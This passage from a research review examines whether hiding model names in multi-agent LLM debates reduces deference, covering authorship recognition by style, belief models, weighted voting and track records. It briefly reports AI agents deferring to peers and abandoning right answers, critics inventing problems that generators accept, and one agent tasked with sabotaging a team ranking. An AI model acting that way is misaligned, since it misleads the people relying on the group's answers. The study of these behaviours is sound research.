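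The contrast between the two columns may also be noise. Both tests included the same version with all names visible, so the results for that version should have matched. In the Gemini group, agents moved 0.407 points toward their peers in one test and 0.469 in the other. This 0.062 gap is larger than three of the four effects in the right-hand column, and it accounts for all of Gemini's positive effect there. With names hidden in both places, the Gemini agents moved 0.432 points, slightly more than the 0.425 they moved with only their peers' names hidden.

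The study therefore does not establish that either channel biased the scores, or that mixed groups react in the opposite way from groups of copies. Its advice to remove names everywhere is still sensible, because a test that leaves a name in the fact-checker's report cannot measure that name's effect.

### Recognition by style

A message without a name or a fixed handle still contains its author's habits. In the minimum-wage example, GPT-5.2 called the claim "not verifiable as stated". Dietrich later noted that GPT-5.2 repeats this phrase almost unchanged across analyses, and that Gemini models sometimes mention that Google trained them. A way of arguing is hard for a program to remove, unlike a mention of Google, which it can find with a simple search and delete.

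Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested how much such habits reveal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analyzed 55 political statements five times under the same instructions. Dietrich removed identifying names from the prompts, then gave the analyses to a model along with the four candidate names.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right model family for 70.4% of the texts, where guessing would give 25%. It recognized 96.9% of Gemini's texts, 79.1% of its own, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. With 40 labeled examples, its accuracy rose to 99.6%. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 24% without examples, no better than chance, although Dietrich tested it on only ten of the statements. With examples, it recognized more of Claude's and Mistral's texts, but only 15.1% of GPT's and 4.9% of Gemini's.

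Dietrich also trained a much smaller model, T5-base, to recognize the authors, with a fifth option for texts by Qwen or Llama. On 24 statements that were not in its training data, it reached an F1 score of 0.978 out of 1. F1 combines how many of an author's texts a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that author. About 440 training texts were enough for nearly the same result, so the operator of a debate system could build such a detector to check whether its anonymized messages can still be traced to their authors.

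Dietrich had suggested in an earlier paper that style would be a weak clue in short texts written to a fixed role, but these results refute that for political analysis. They may overstate how much style reveals about the author in debates, though, because he generated the texts at a temperature of 0.3, and lower temperatures make a model's wording more predictable. Choi and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in their debates, and Dietrich expects style to be less distinctive at such settings.

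Other kinds of text also reveal their authors. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simple statistical classifier identified the model family from a single output 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from the choice of subject, since most families tended to produce creative writing and DeepSeek's models almost never did. Agents in a debate all write about the same question, so their choice of subject can't identify them.

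The newest models don't need a list of candidates to identify a text's author. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers and asked five models who had written each text. The table shows how often they named the right developer.

| Model that guessed | Texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Texts by eight other developers' models |
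|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The models' explanations mention both tone and punctuation. They describe GPT as hedging its claims and leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude as putting spaces around its dashes, and Gemini as mixing curly and straight quotation marks. A program could standardize the punctuation without changing the argument, but the differences in tone would remain.

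Exact versions were much harder to identify. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. When it was wrong, it usually named an older model from the same developer. Failing to identify the version does little to prevent bias toward a model family or developer, because that bias does not depend on the version.

Wrong guesses about authorship could also cause bias, because identity bias depends on who the reader thinks the author is. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues say this is consistent with reports that the developers of both models trained on Claude's output. An agent that favors Claude might therefore also favor an anonymous answer from Kimi K3, as it might if the answer were falsely labeled as Claude's.

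Style can separate authors only in a group that mixes different models. In the main experiments of Choi and colleagues, all the agents were copies of one model, which helps explain why removing the ownership mark worked so well. In a mixed group, an agent that recognizes its own style can still identify its own text after the program removes the mark, so any self-preference that comes from recognition can return.

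We don't know whether agents do this during a debate, because the studies of style told models to identify the author. An agent working on the cube question has no such instruction and may never consider who wrote the answers. Del Giudice and colleagues found little sign that style mattered in their unlabeled groups, but their small open-weight models were poor at recognizing even their own family. The frontier models in the table are far better at it, so that result may not hold for them. To test this directly, researchers could have another model rewrite the same answer in the styles of Claude, GPT and Gemini, then check whether an agent accepts some versions more readily than others.

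The obvious defense is to have one model rewrite every answer before the others read it, much as a Delphi coordinator summarizes the experts' reasons. Dietrich recommends this but warns that rewriting can change the meaning. It also adds a request for every answer, and an error by the rewriting model would reach every reader. Rewriting may not fully hide the author either. Desai and colleagues found that it only partly protected human authors, because a text's content also pointed to its author. Passing on only the final letters would remove almost every trace of style, but agent 1 would then never see the factorization that shows why D is right.

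## Does anonymity reduce harmful deference and improve the final answer?

In Choi and colleagues' debates, removing the ownership mark made agents less likely to abandon right answers. The clearest case is Qwen 32B on the medical questions. The share of right answers agents gave up for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the share of wrong answers they gave up for a peer's right one fell by only 14.9%. In most other combinations of model and benchmark, harmful revision also fell proportionally more than beneficial revision.

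However, when Choi and colleagues tested Qwen 7B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS-20B on all four benchmarks, the accuracy of the groups' final answers was largely the same with and without the mark.

### Why fewer harmful revisions did not raise accuracy

Suppose two copies of a model disagree, one of them is right, and each reads the other's answer. If labels identifying who wrote each answer make both copies defer, they swap answers, and the group still has one right answer. Without the labels, both are more likely to keep their own answers, which also leaves the group with one right answer. Anonymity has then prevented both a harmful revision and a beneficial one.

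A larger percentage fall in harmful revision can be part of the same pattern. In an example using the original study's belief model, each copy has a belief mass of 5 on the right answer, 0.5 on the wrong one and 0.5 on everything else. As in the earlier worked example, the identity weights with the mark are 1 for an agent's own answer and 4 for its peer's, and without it both are 2.5. The table compares this example with estimates for Qwen 32B on the medical questions.

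| | Model, with mark | Model, without mark | Qwen 32B, with mark | Qwen 32B, without mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent adopts its peer's wrong answer | 41% | 27% | 68% | 24% |
| Wrong agent adopts its peer's right answer | 82% | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Agent ends up right, averaged over the two | 68% | 68% | 62% | 77% |

In the belief model, anonymity lowers the rates of harmful and beneficial revision by 14 percentage points each, and the agents end up right as often as they do without it. Because the harmful rate was lower to begin with, it falls by a third, while the beneficial rate falls by only a sixth. A larger relative fall in harmful revision is therefore weak evidence that anonymity helps.

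Qwen 32B seems to have done better than this. The estimates in the table combine the two relative falls with the model's Conformity scores, which were 80.0% with the mark and 51.2% without it. They assume that right and wrong agents were equally common among the disagreements, as they should be among copies, and that agents switched about as often when both answers were wrong. If so, harmful revision fell by 44 percentage points and beneficial revision by 14, so anonymity made agents about 15 points more likely to end a disagreement with the right answer. But each rate is probably based on only 50 or 60 cases, and Choi and colleagues chose this combination as an illustration.

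Even a real gain of that size would barely show in overall accuracy. The published rates are consistent with 125 disagreements among 1,360 agent-question pairs (five agents and 272 questions), or 9%. A 15-point gain on those disagreements would raise the agents' average accuracy by about 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of a group's accuracy on 272 questions (about 2 points).

The final vote hides more of the gain. Suppose four of five agents start out right, and each agent reads one peer's answer, with no two reading the same one. Only one of the right agents then reads the wrong answer. Even if that agent switches and the wrong agent doesn't correct itself, three of the five answers are still right, so the group's final answer is too.

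With three right agents and two wrong ones, the mark slightly raises the chance that the vote fails. If the two wrong agents agree and one of them reads the other, only one right agent and one wrong agent read a peer who disagrees with them. The vote then fails only if that right agent gives up its answer and that wrong agent keeps its own. Using the estimated rates for Qwen 32B, and assuming that agents keep their answer when their peer agrees, the chance of failure is about 6% with the mark and 5% without it.

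Anonymity could help more when only two of the five agents start with the right answer, because the group then needs one agent to hold firm and another to correct itself. The same arithmetic gives a 29% chance of success with the mark and 59% without it. Both figures are probably too high, because questions that most copies get wrong are hard, and agents are less likely to recognize the right answer to them. Such questions are also only part of any benchmark.

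### Five cases where anonymity did worse

Choi and colleagues also examined five GPQA questions where anonymity seemed to do harm. In each, a Llama 8B agent began with the right answer and kept it in the standard debate but not in the anonymous one. In four cases, the anonymous agent gave the responses equal weight and settled on a wrong answer. In the fifth, it reasoned at great length and never stated a final answer.

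The researchers blame weaknesses of the model, such as being too easily persuaded by flawed arguments, rather than anonymity. That explanation fits the fifth case better than the other four. Anonymization is meant to give each response equal weight, which can hurt an agent that has a good answer. The mark at least lets a stubborn agent keep its answer. Still, the researchers selected these five cases because anonymity had done worse in them, and the models' replies are partly random, so the cases cannot show how often this happens.

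### Why the expected belief stays constant

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason not to expect better accuracy. They prove that, in their belief model, an agent's belief in each answer is a martingale, meaning that a round of debate can raise or lower it but the expected change is zero.

The proof is short. Let Z be an agent's total belief mass and p the share of it on some answer, so that the mass on that answer is Zp. In the next round, the agent adds weight for its own previous answer and for each peer's. Call the total added weight W. If every agent gives this answer with the same probability p, then on average a share p of the new weight goes to it. The agent's expected new belief is

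(Zp + Wp) / (Z + W) = p.

The average doesn't depend on how the total weight W is split between the agent and its peers, so anonymity, which changes only the split, can't change it. For example, with a mass of 3 out of 6 on the right answer and a W of 5, the expected mass after the exchange is 5.5 out of 11, so the expected belief stays at one half whether the weights are 1 and 4 or 2.5 and 2.5.

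The key assumption is that all agents draw their answers from the same distribution. Copies of one model with the same instructions meet this assumption at the start. After one round, they may have read different answers, so their beliefs can differ within a debate. But the result still holds, because no copy has an advantage over the others when averaged over many debates.

The model also assumes that an answer adds the same weight whether the argument for it is good or bad. Debate cannot systematically favor the truth if arguments carry no information about what is true, so the proof's result follows mostly from this assumption. Real agents may do better, and the estimates for Qwen 32B suggest that they did in at least one case. The belief model requires the two kinds of revision to fall by the same number of points, and in those estimates they did not.

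Debate can also lower a group's accuracy without changing the agents' average belief. Three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time will reach the right answer by majority vote 64.8% of the time. If debate leads all three to copy one of them, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 60%.

### When the agents hold different beliefs

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which trains models for debate, states the condition more precisely. The average belief of the peers an agent reads must equal the agent's own. This condition usually fails in a mixed group, where some models know more than others. The calculation below, which does not appear in the work of Choi and colleagues, extends the proof to such a group.

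Suppose agent i believes in the right answer with probability p_i and reads one peer, agent j, whose probability is p_j. As before, w_i and w_j are the weights that agent i gives to its own answer and its peer's, and W is their sum. The expected new belief is

(Z p_i + w_i p_i + w_j p_j) / (Z + W),

which differs from p_i by

w_j (p_j − p_i) / (Z + W).

If the two beliefs are equal, the change is zero, as in the original proof. Otherwise, agent i moves toward its peer on average, and moves further the more weight it gives to the peer's answer.

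Suppose Z is 6, p_i is 0.5 and p_j is 0.8. If agent i gives weight 1 to its own answer and 4 to its peer's, it gains 4 × 0.3 / 11, or 0.109. Anonymity makes both weights 2.5, which reduces the gain to 0.068, so the weaker agent learns less from its peer.

But the stronger agent also reads the weaker one and loses belief in the right answer. In the next table, both agents have a starting mass of 6 and a total weight of 5. An agent that defers gives its peer a weight of 4, while a firm agent gives its peer 1.

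| Who defers when the mark is visible | Change in weaker agent | Change in stronger agent | Average change with mark | Average change without mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.109 | −0.109 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the weaker agent | +0.109 | −0.027 | +0.041 | 0 |
| Only the stronger agent | +0.027 | −0.109 | −0.041 | 0 |

Without the identity mark, the weaker agent gains 0.068 and the stronger one loses the same amount, so their average does not change. Whether anonymity helps depends on which agent deferred when the mark was present. If only the weaker agent deferred, anonymity removes useful deference. If only the stronger agent deferred, anonymity prevents a loss. If both deferred equally, anonymity changes how far each agent moves but not their average.

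The example assumes that the agents are equally confident, meaning they have the same total mass. It also assumes that anonymity leads to exactly equal weights, which is doubtful in a mixed group where agents may recognize a style. Its main use is to show that a designer needs to know whether the right agents are deferring, as well as how much they defer.

Other changes can make expected belief in the right answer rise during debate without revealing who wrote each answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues gave right answers more influence than wrong ones, and accuracy improved. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief in the right answer also rises if agents attach confidence scores to their answers and the scores tend to be higher when the answers are right. It also suggests starting with more varied answers, which raises the initial chance of success,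 but expected belief then stays constant during the debate.

### Beliefs that rise above every starting level

Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tracked agents' beliefs from round to round in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, so the belief model can be compared with real debates. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each listed the five diseases it considered most likely, with probabilities, then revised its answer over five rounds after reading its own previous answer and one peer's. The researchers ran each of ten cases three times per model.

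An agent's probability for the right disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting probability of any agent in 77% of the runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with GPT-OSS-20B. In one Llama run on a COVID case, the probability climbed from 0.60 to 0.93.

This rules out the simplest theories of group opinion, in which each agent moves toward an average of the opinions around it, because an average of numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 can't reach 0.9. Pokharel and Dantu propose that each agent also has a hidden "anchor", a belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion. If the anchor lies outside the range of the first answers, the agent's stated opinion can move outside that range too.

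These rises alone don't contradict the belief model of Choi and colleagues, though. Agents in that model add up answers instead of averaging beliefs. If every agent starts at 0.50 with a mass of 6, and one of them then counts two right answers with a total weight of 5, its belief rises to 8/11, or 0.73. The model keeps the expected belief constant, which only requires that falls in other runs balance such rises. Large rises can even be common. A probability that starts at 0.60 and stays constant on average can reach 0.93 in up to 0.60/0.93, or 65%, of runs. Pokharel and Dantu recorded the largest rise in each run, not the average change, so we can't tell from their figures whether belief in the right answer tended to increase.

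The predictability of belief changes is better evidence that beliefs tend to move in a particular direction, because without such a tendency nobody could forecast the next change. For Llama, anchors estimated from two runs of a case explained 44% of the variation in belief changes in the third run, compared with about 5% for the averaging theories. Llama's opinions therefore seem to have had a direction that the exchange of answers cannot explain.

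This result holds only for Llama. For Qwen, the anchors on average predicted no better than simple averaging, and for GPT-OSS they did worse than assuming the mean change. Even for Llama, the fit was uneven. On the COVID case, debates that the researchers simulated from the opening answers closely matched the real levels of belief but poorly predicted the changes from one round to the next.

A shift in beliefs toward an anchor is also not necessarily an improvement, because the anchor can pull toward a wrong disease as easily as toward the right one. Llama's beliefs moved the most, but its groups ended on the right disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models. The study suggests that the belief model leaves out something real about how models deliberate, but it gives no reason to think that the missing part makes groups more accurate, with or without anonymity.

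### Does deliberation itself improve accuracy?

If debate adds little, removing a bias from it can't add much either. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues compared debates among five agents with a simple vote over the agents' first answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions when every agent read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
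| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did best for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Copying would produce some of this, since a vote among agents that have converged is little more reliable than one agent's answer.

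Copying does not explain all of these results. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time and a vote 99% of the time, but the accuracy of debating groups fell to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. The scores are consistent with a set of 100 questions, which would put 67% about three standard errors below the single agent's accuracy. These agents appear to have talked one another out of right answers, which should not happen if debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged. Llama's arithmetic accuracy instead rose from 73.2% for one agent to 85% after five rounds, although a vote still reached 89%. Du and colleagues had earlier found that debate beat a vote on arithmetic, so the result depends on the model and the setup as well as the task.

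Debate has similarly mixed results with newer models. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied data cleaning at Meta with two agents, a generator that proposed an answer and a critic that challenged it. When the task was to find errors in a table, debate raised Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 score from 0.191 to 0.465. When the task was to write a series of cleaning steps, debate lowered the share of steps that referred to real columns for all four models. The share fell by 1.6 points for Claude, which could be due to chance, and by 15.5 points for DeepSeek R1.

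The critic often invented problems, and the generator accepted them. Parmar and colleagues express the balance as a condition. Let g be the chance that the generator's first answer is right, c the chance that the critic judges it correctly, and f the chance that the generator can repair a fault once the critic has found it. Debate helps if

f × c / (1 − c) > g / (1 − g).

With a critic that is right 80% of the time and a generator that can repair 75% of faults, the left side is 3, so debate helps only if the generator is right less than 75% of the time. Tang and Lin described the same balance between beneficial and harmful revision, but here it applies to two agents with different jobs. This balance helps explain why debate was useful for finding errors, which a critic can check against the table one at a time.

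In that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding errors also rose greatly with debate, but mostly because the grading program couldn't read 87 of its 100 answers without debate. Clearer formatting instructions alone removed almost all of debate's advantage.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of a scientific question before a judge. The debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

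The researchers also put AI judges into panels of three to seven, but neither voting nor deliberating significantly improved the panels' accuracy. When similar judges deliberated, an outnumbered judge was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. If judges give up right answers because wrong arguments persuade them, hiding who made those arguments won't prevent it.

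### Named and anonymous debates among newer models

Few studies directly compare named and anonymous deliberation with recent models, and none isolates the effect of a developer's name on the accuracy of agents' answers.

Parmar and colleagues tested anonymity in their data-cleaning debates by replacing the role labels with neutral identifiers. Over 50 tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, the share of cleaning steps that referred to real columns rose by 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). They still recommend anonymity because it adds no overhead. With so few tasks, the study would probably have missed a small effect. The labels also identified the agents' roles, not which model was speaking.

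Dietrich did hide model names, but the political statements in that experiment have no right answers, so it could not measure accuracy at all.

The strongest evidence that hiding names improves a group's result comes from smaller open-weight models. In Del Giudice and colleagues' GPQA-Diamond test, groups shown true model family names succeeded about a tenth less often than unlabeled groups, although failed elections may account for part of the difference.

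An experiment to fill this gap would give a mixed group of current models the same questions with true names, with false names and with no names, and record every agent's answer before and after each exchange. It would also need a vote over the first answers as a baseline, because otherwise a gain from combining several models could be mistaken for a gain from deliberation.

### An anonymous council on eye disease

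In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) adapted Karpathy's *LLM Council* to 100 written cases of eye disease. They formed three councils of four models each, the first consisting of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

Each member first wrote a diagnosis, four alternatives and a treatment plan. The members then reviewed and ranked the anonymous responses, as in Karpathy's program. The chair read the responses and reviews before writing the council's answer. Unlike the chair in Karpathy's program, it saw the responses without names. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results against specialists' reference answers.

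| Council | Members' average accuracy | Council's accuracy | Members' harmful answers | Council's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Faster commercial models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-weight models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and the councils kept their advantage when OpenAI's o4-mini graded the answers instead. That check matters because the first grader was a Claude model and two of the councils had Claude members.

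The councils clearly beat their average member but did not always beat their best one. GPT-5.2 on its own gave harmful answers in 9% of cases, while its council did so in 16%. Both GPT-5.2 models also wrote more complete treatment plans than their councils did. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that deliberation may dilute a strong answer when the other members are weaker.

We can't tell from this study how much anonymity contributed to the gain, because every council was anonymous. The study also didn't compare the councils with a vote over the first diagnoses, or with a chair that read the four responses without the reviews. The improvement could therefore come from the rankings, the chair's own judgment, or having four answers to choose from. The members didn't revise their answers after reading one another's, so they had no chance to defer in the way that debating agents do. Visible names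 could have affected only the rankings and the chair's final choice. Rerunning the same 100 cases with names visible would show whether they have that effect.

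## When is it useful to know who is speaking?

When some models are right more often than others, hiding names removes evidence about which answer is correct. Anyone who can't see the names has to treat a strong model's answer like a weak one's. The size of this loss depends mainly on how much the models differ in accuracy and on whether the label identifies the stronger one.

### Weighting votes by skill

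Suppose several models vote on a question with two options, A and B, that are equally likely to be right. A vote for A from a model with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favor of A by p/(1 − p). If the models' errors are independent, the multipliers combine, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best possible rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each model has the weight

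log(p / (1 − p)).

In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) credit this result to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who published it in 1982. A model that does no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero.

Take three models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the strong model wins even when the other two agree against it, and the group is right 90% of the time. An equal vote is right if both weaker models are right, or if they split and the strong model is right:

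0.6 × 0.6 + (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) × 0.9 = 79.2%.

Ignoring who gave which answer costs this group almost 11 points.

In practice, the label "best" may be wrong. Suppose it goes to the strong model with probability q and otherwise to one of the weaker ones. Following the label then gives the right answer with probability 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 + 0.3q, which beats the equal vote only if q is above 0.64. That accuracy is easy to reach when the gap between models is this large. A designer who tested each model on just ten questions and picked the top scorer, breaking ties at random, would pick the strong model about 90% of the time.

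Knowing who is speaking can also do harm. If three models were each right 90% of the time, an equal vote would be right 97.2% of the time, and following any one model instead would lose about 7 points of accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that, when voters are only slightly better or worse than chance, the advantage of weighting votes by skill rather than equally grows as the voters' accuracies become more spread out.

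*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to questions with K options, where the weight becomes log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With six options, two 60% models that agree outweigh the 90% model, because models that err independently rarely choose the same wrong option.

### When the voters share their mistakes

Language models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

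If ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, N votes contain about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models used as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Shared errors make the equal vote worse in the three-model example. The next table varies the correlation ρ between the two weaker models' errors while keeping the strong model's errors independent of theirs. The required q is 0.64(1 − ρ).

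| Correlation between the weaker models | Equal vote | Following the strong model | Label must be right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.39 | 71.7% | 90% | 39% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 90% | 0% |

In the last row, the weaker models always vote together and always win. Their overlap with the strong model matters less. If the weaker models were right only on questions that the strong model also got right, and their errors were otherwise independent, the equal vote would still score 80%.

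Shared errors are a second reason to want to know who is speaking. If six independent 60% models agree on a two-option question, they outweigh the 90% model. But six copies that always give the same answer should count as one voter, and a reader of anonymous answers can't tell the two cases apart.

Models' names are only a rough guide to which ones make the same mistakes, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared mistakes among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. A designer who needs to know how often two models make the same mistakes should measure it on past questions.

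### Teams that know their expert

A true label helps only if the agents use it well. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* compares teams with and without a labeled expert. Four different models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. Each set had 100 questions.

| Questions | Team without the label | Team with the label | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
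| MMLU-Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The label raised accuracy on four of the five sets, which is the best evidence that identity can be worth revealing. But no real system could supply this label, because the researchers used the answer key to choose, for each question, a member that had answered it correctly whenever there was one. No team matched the last column, which shows the accuracy a team would reach by always following the label.

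The label did even less in a task where teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's reasoning for the correct ranking. The teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert's without the label and 82% larger with it. In one transcript, the expert explained why a heating unit was a low priority on the sunlit side of the Moon. Another agent agreed but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse relative to their expert, and so did larger teams.

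Averaging members' views may also protect a team from sabotage. Teams lost little when one member tried to sabotage the ranking, perhaps because averaging diluted that member's views too. An agent that deferred fully to a labeled expert would lose this protection if the label were false.

### The doctor and the assistant

Choi and colleagues tested whether anonymity stops agents from learning from an expert. They gave the medical questions to the group of Qwen 7B copies with different roles and measured how often agents adopted a disagreeing peer's answer.

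| Peer's role | With the ownership mark | Without it | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 52.2% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| General assistant | 64.3% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Anonymity reduced conformity to both peers by a third. Choi and colleagues conclude that it reduces deference in general, not specifically to the expert. They also note that the agents followed the assistant more often than the doctor even with the mark.

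However, the "doctor" was no more expert than the other role. Both scored about 80% on these questions when working alone, so an agent had no reason to prefer the doctor. The readers also never saw the word "doctor", so anonymizing could not hide it from them.

The samples may also be very small. The paper gives no counts, but the rates match 12 and 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant. If those are the real counts, the identical falls come from only four and three replies, and the match is probably a coincidence. The test therefore provides little evidence about groups in which one model knows much more than the others. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it reflects real differences in expertise, and leave larger gaps in expertise to future work.

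### Names for the orchestrator only

A deliberation can use identity without biasing the agents if only the orchestrator, the program that runs the deliberation, knows who is speaking. The agents read anonymous answers, and the orchestrator uses its record of who wrote each one to weight the agents' final votes. The agents then cannot defer to a famous name and do not have to judge how much weight a name deserves.

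Ai and colleagues tested weighting without debate by combining the answers of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

| Task | Equal vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two replies | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

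The weighted vote beat the equal vote each time, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These four models were fairly close in ability, and the gain reached 14.2 points in other combinations. On MMLU, though, GPT-4o alone did better than either vote. With independent errors and exact weights, the weighted vote should have beaten GPT-4o, so shared mistakes or imprecise weights probably explain why it didn't. When at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote was right only 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the equal vote.

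The vote takes almost no computation. Most of the effort goes into measuring how accurate each model is. Telling a 91% model from an 89% one takes about 1,800 questions with known answers, if a difference of two standard errors is enough and the models' errors are independent. Ai and colleagues estimated accuracy without an answer key, using how often the models agreed with one another, but with this method models that make the same mistakes will look more accurate than they are.

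Weighted voting also requires answers that the orchestrator can match, such as letters or numbers, so it can't combine four essays. The weights are also based on the assumption that agents answer independently, but debate makes their final answers depend on one another. The weights therefore suit the agents' first answers better, and Ai and colleagues did not test them after an anonymous debate.

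### Track records instead of names

Overall accuracy can mislead when a model is good at mathematics and poor at history. A record of the model's results on similar questions is more informative than its name, and doesn't evoke readers' associations with the developer. Models in the earlier experiments with described peers also responded to a claimed track record, so the record needs to be true.

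In *Σ-Mem*, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) built a program that keeps such records. After each question, it records which peers were right. To score a peer on a new question, it counts each of the peer's past answers as +1 if right and −1 if wrong. It multiplies each result by the square of the similarity between the old question and the new one, gradually discounts older results, and adds them up.

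For example, suppose a peer was right on three mathematics questions and wrong on one history question, with a similarity of 0.9 within a subject and 0.1 between the two, and no discount for age. The peer's score is 3 × 0.81 − 0.01 = 2.42 on a new mathematics question and 3 × 0.01 − 0.81 = −0.78 on a new history question. The program can send the question to the peer with the highest score or use the scores as voting weights. It also records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, so that a coordinating model can allow for this when they agree.

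On subjects the program was not trained on, choosing a peer by these scores beat both a majority vote and the best fixed peer. Accuracy also rose as the program received more feedback. The main drawback is that somebody has to establish the right answer after each decision to provide this feedback. That is realistic for code that either passes or fails its tests, but less so for medical or political judgments. Another limitation is that all five coordinating models came from the Qwen family.

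Agents may ignore their peers' track records when they have to read the records themselves. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer new questions using the peers' current answers and a history of five rounds in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong. As a check, they reversed the peers' reliability at test time.

A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the reversal. But when the peers' reasoning was visible, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. The models apparently judged the current answers and made little use of the record. Qwen still depended heavily on its peers, however, because its accuracy on mathematics dropped to 48.7% when both were wrong.

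Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two requests. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the current answers. On programming questions where the peers gave only their answers, the split raised the accuracy of the untrained Qwen model from 50.0% to 75.7% and that of Llama 3.2 3B from 37.8% to 63.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 74 questions, but gains of 26 points are too large to be noise. However, peers that are always right or always wrong are much easier to profile than real ones.

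The method requires an extra request and a stored history. It can also undo some of the anonymity, because a record as exact as "43 of 57 right" can identify a speaker the way a fixed handle does. Broad bands, such as "usually right on similar questions", would reveal less.

### Independent answers first

In the first round of a standard debate, every agent already answers before reading any other agent's answer. Storing these answers gives the orchestrator a set of votes that no peer has influenced. It can weight them by each agent's skill or use them to check whether the discussion helped.

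Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Group Perspective Matters* that these first votes are worth keeping. They compared a standard debate with a majority vote among agents that answered separately, and averaged the results over four sets of questions in each subject area.

| Model and subject | Separate answers | Debate | Tokens per question, separate | Tokens per question, debate |
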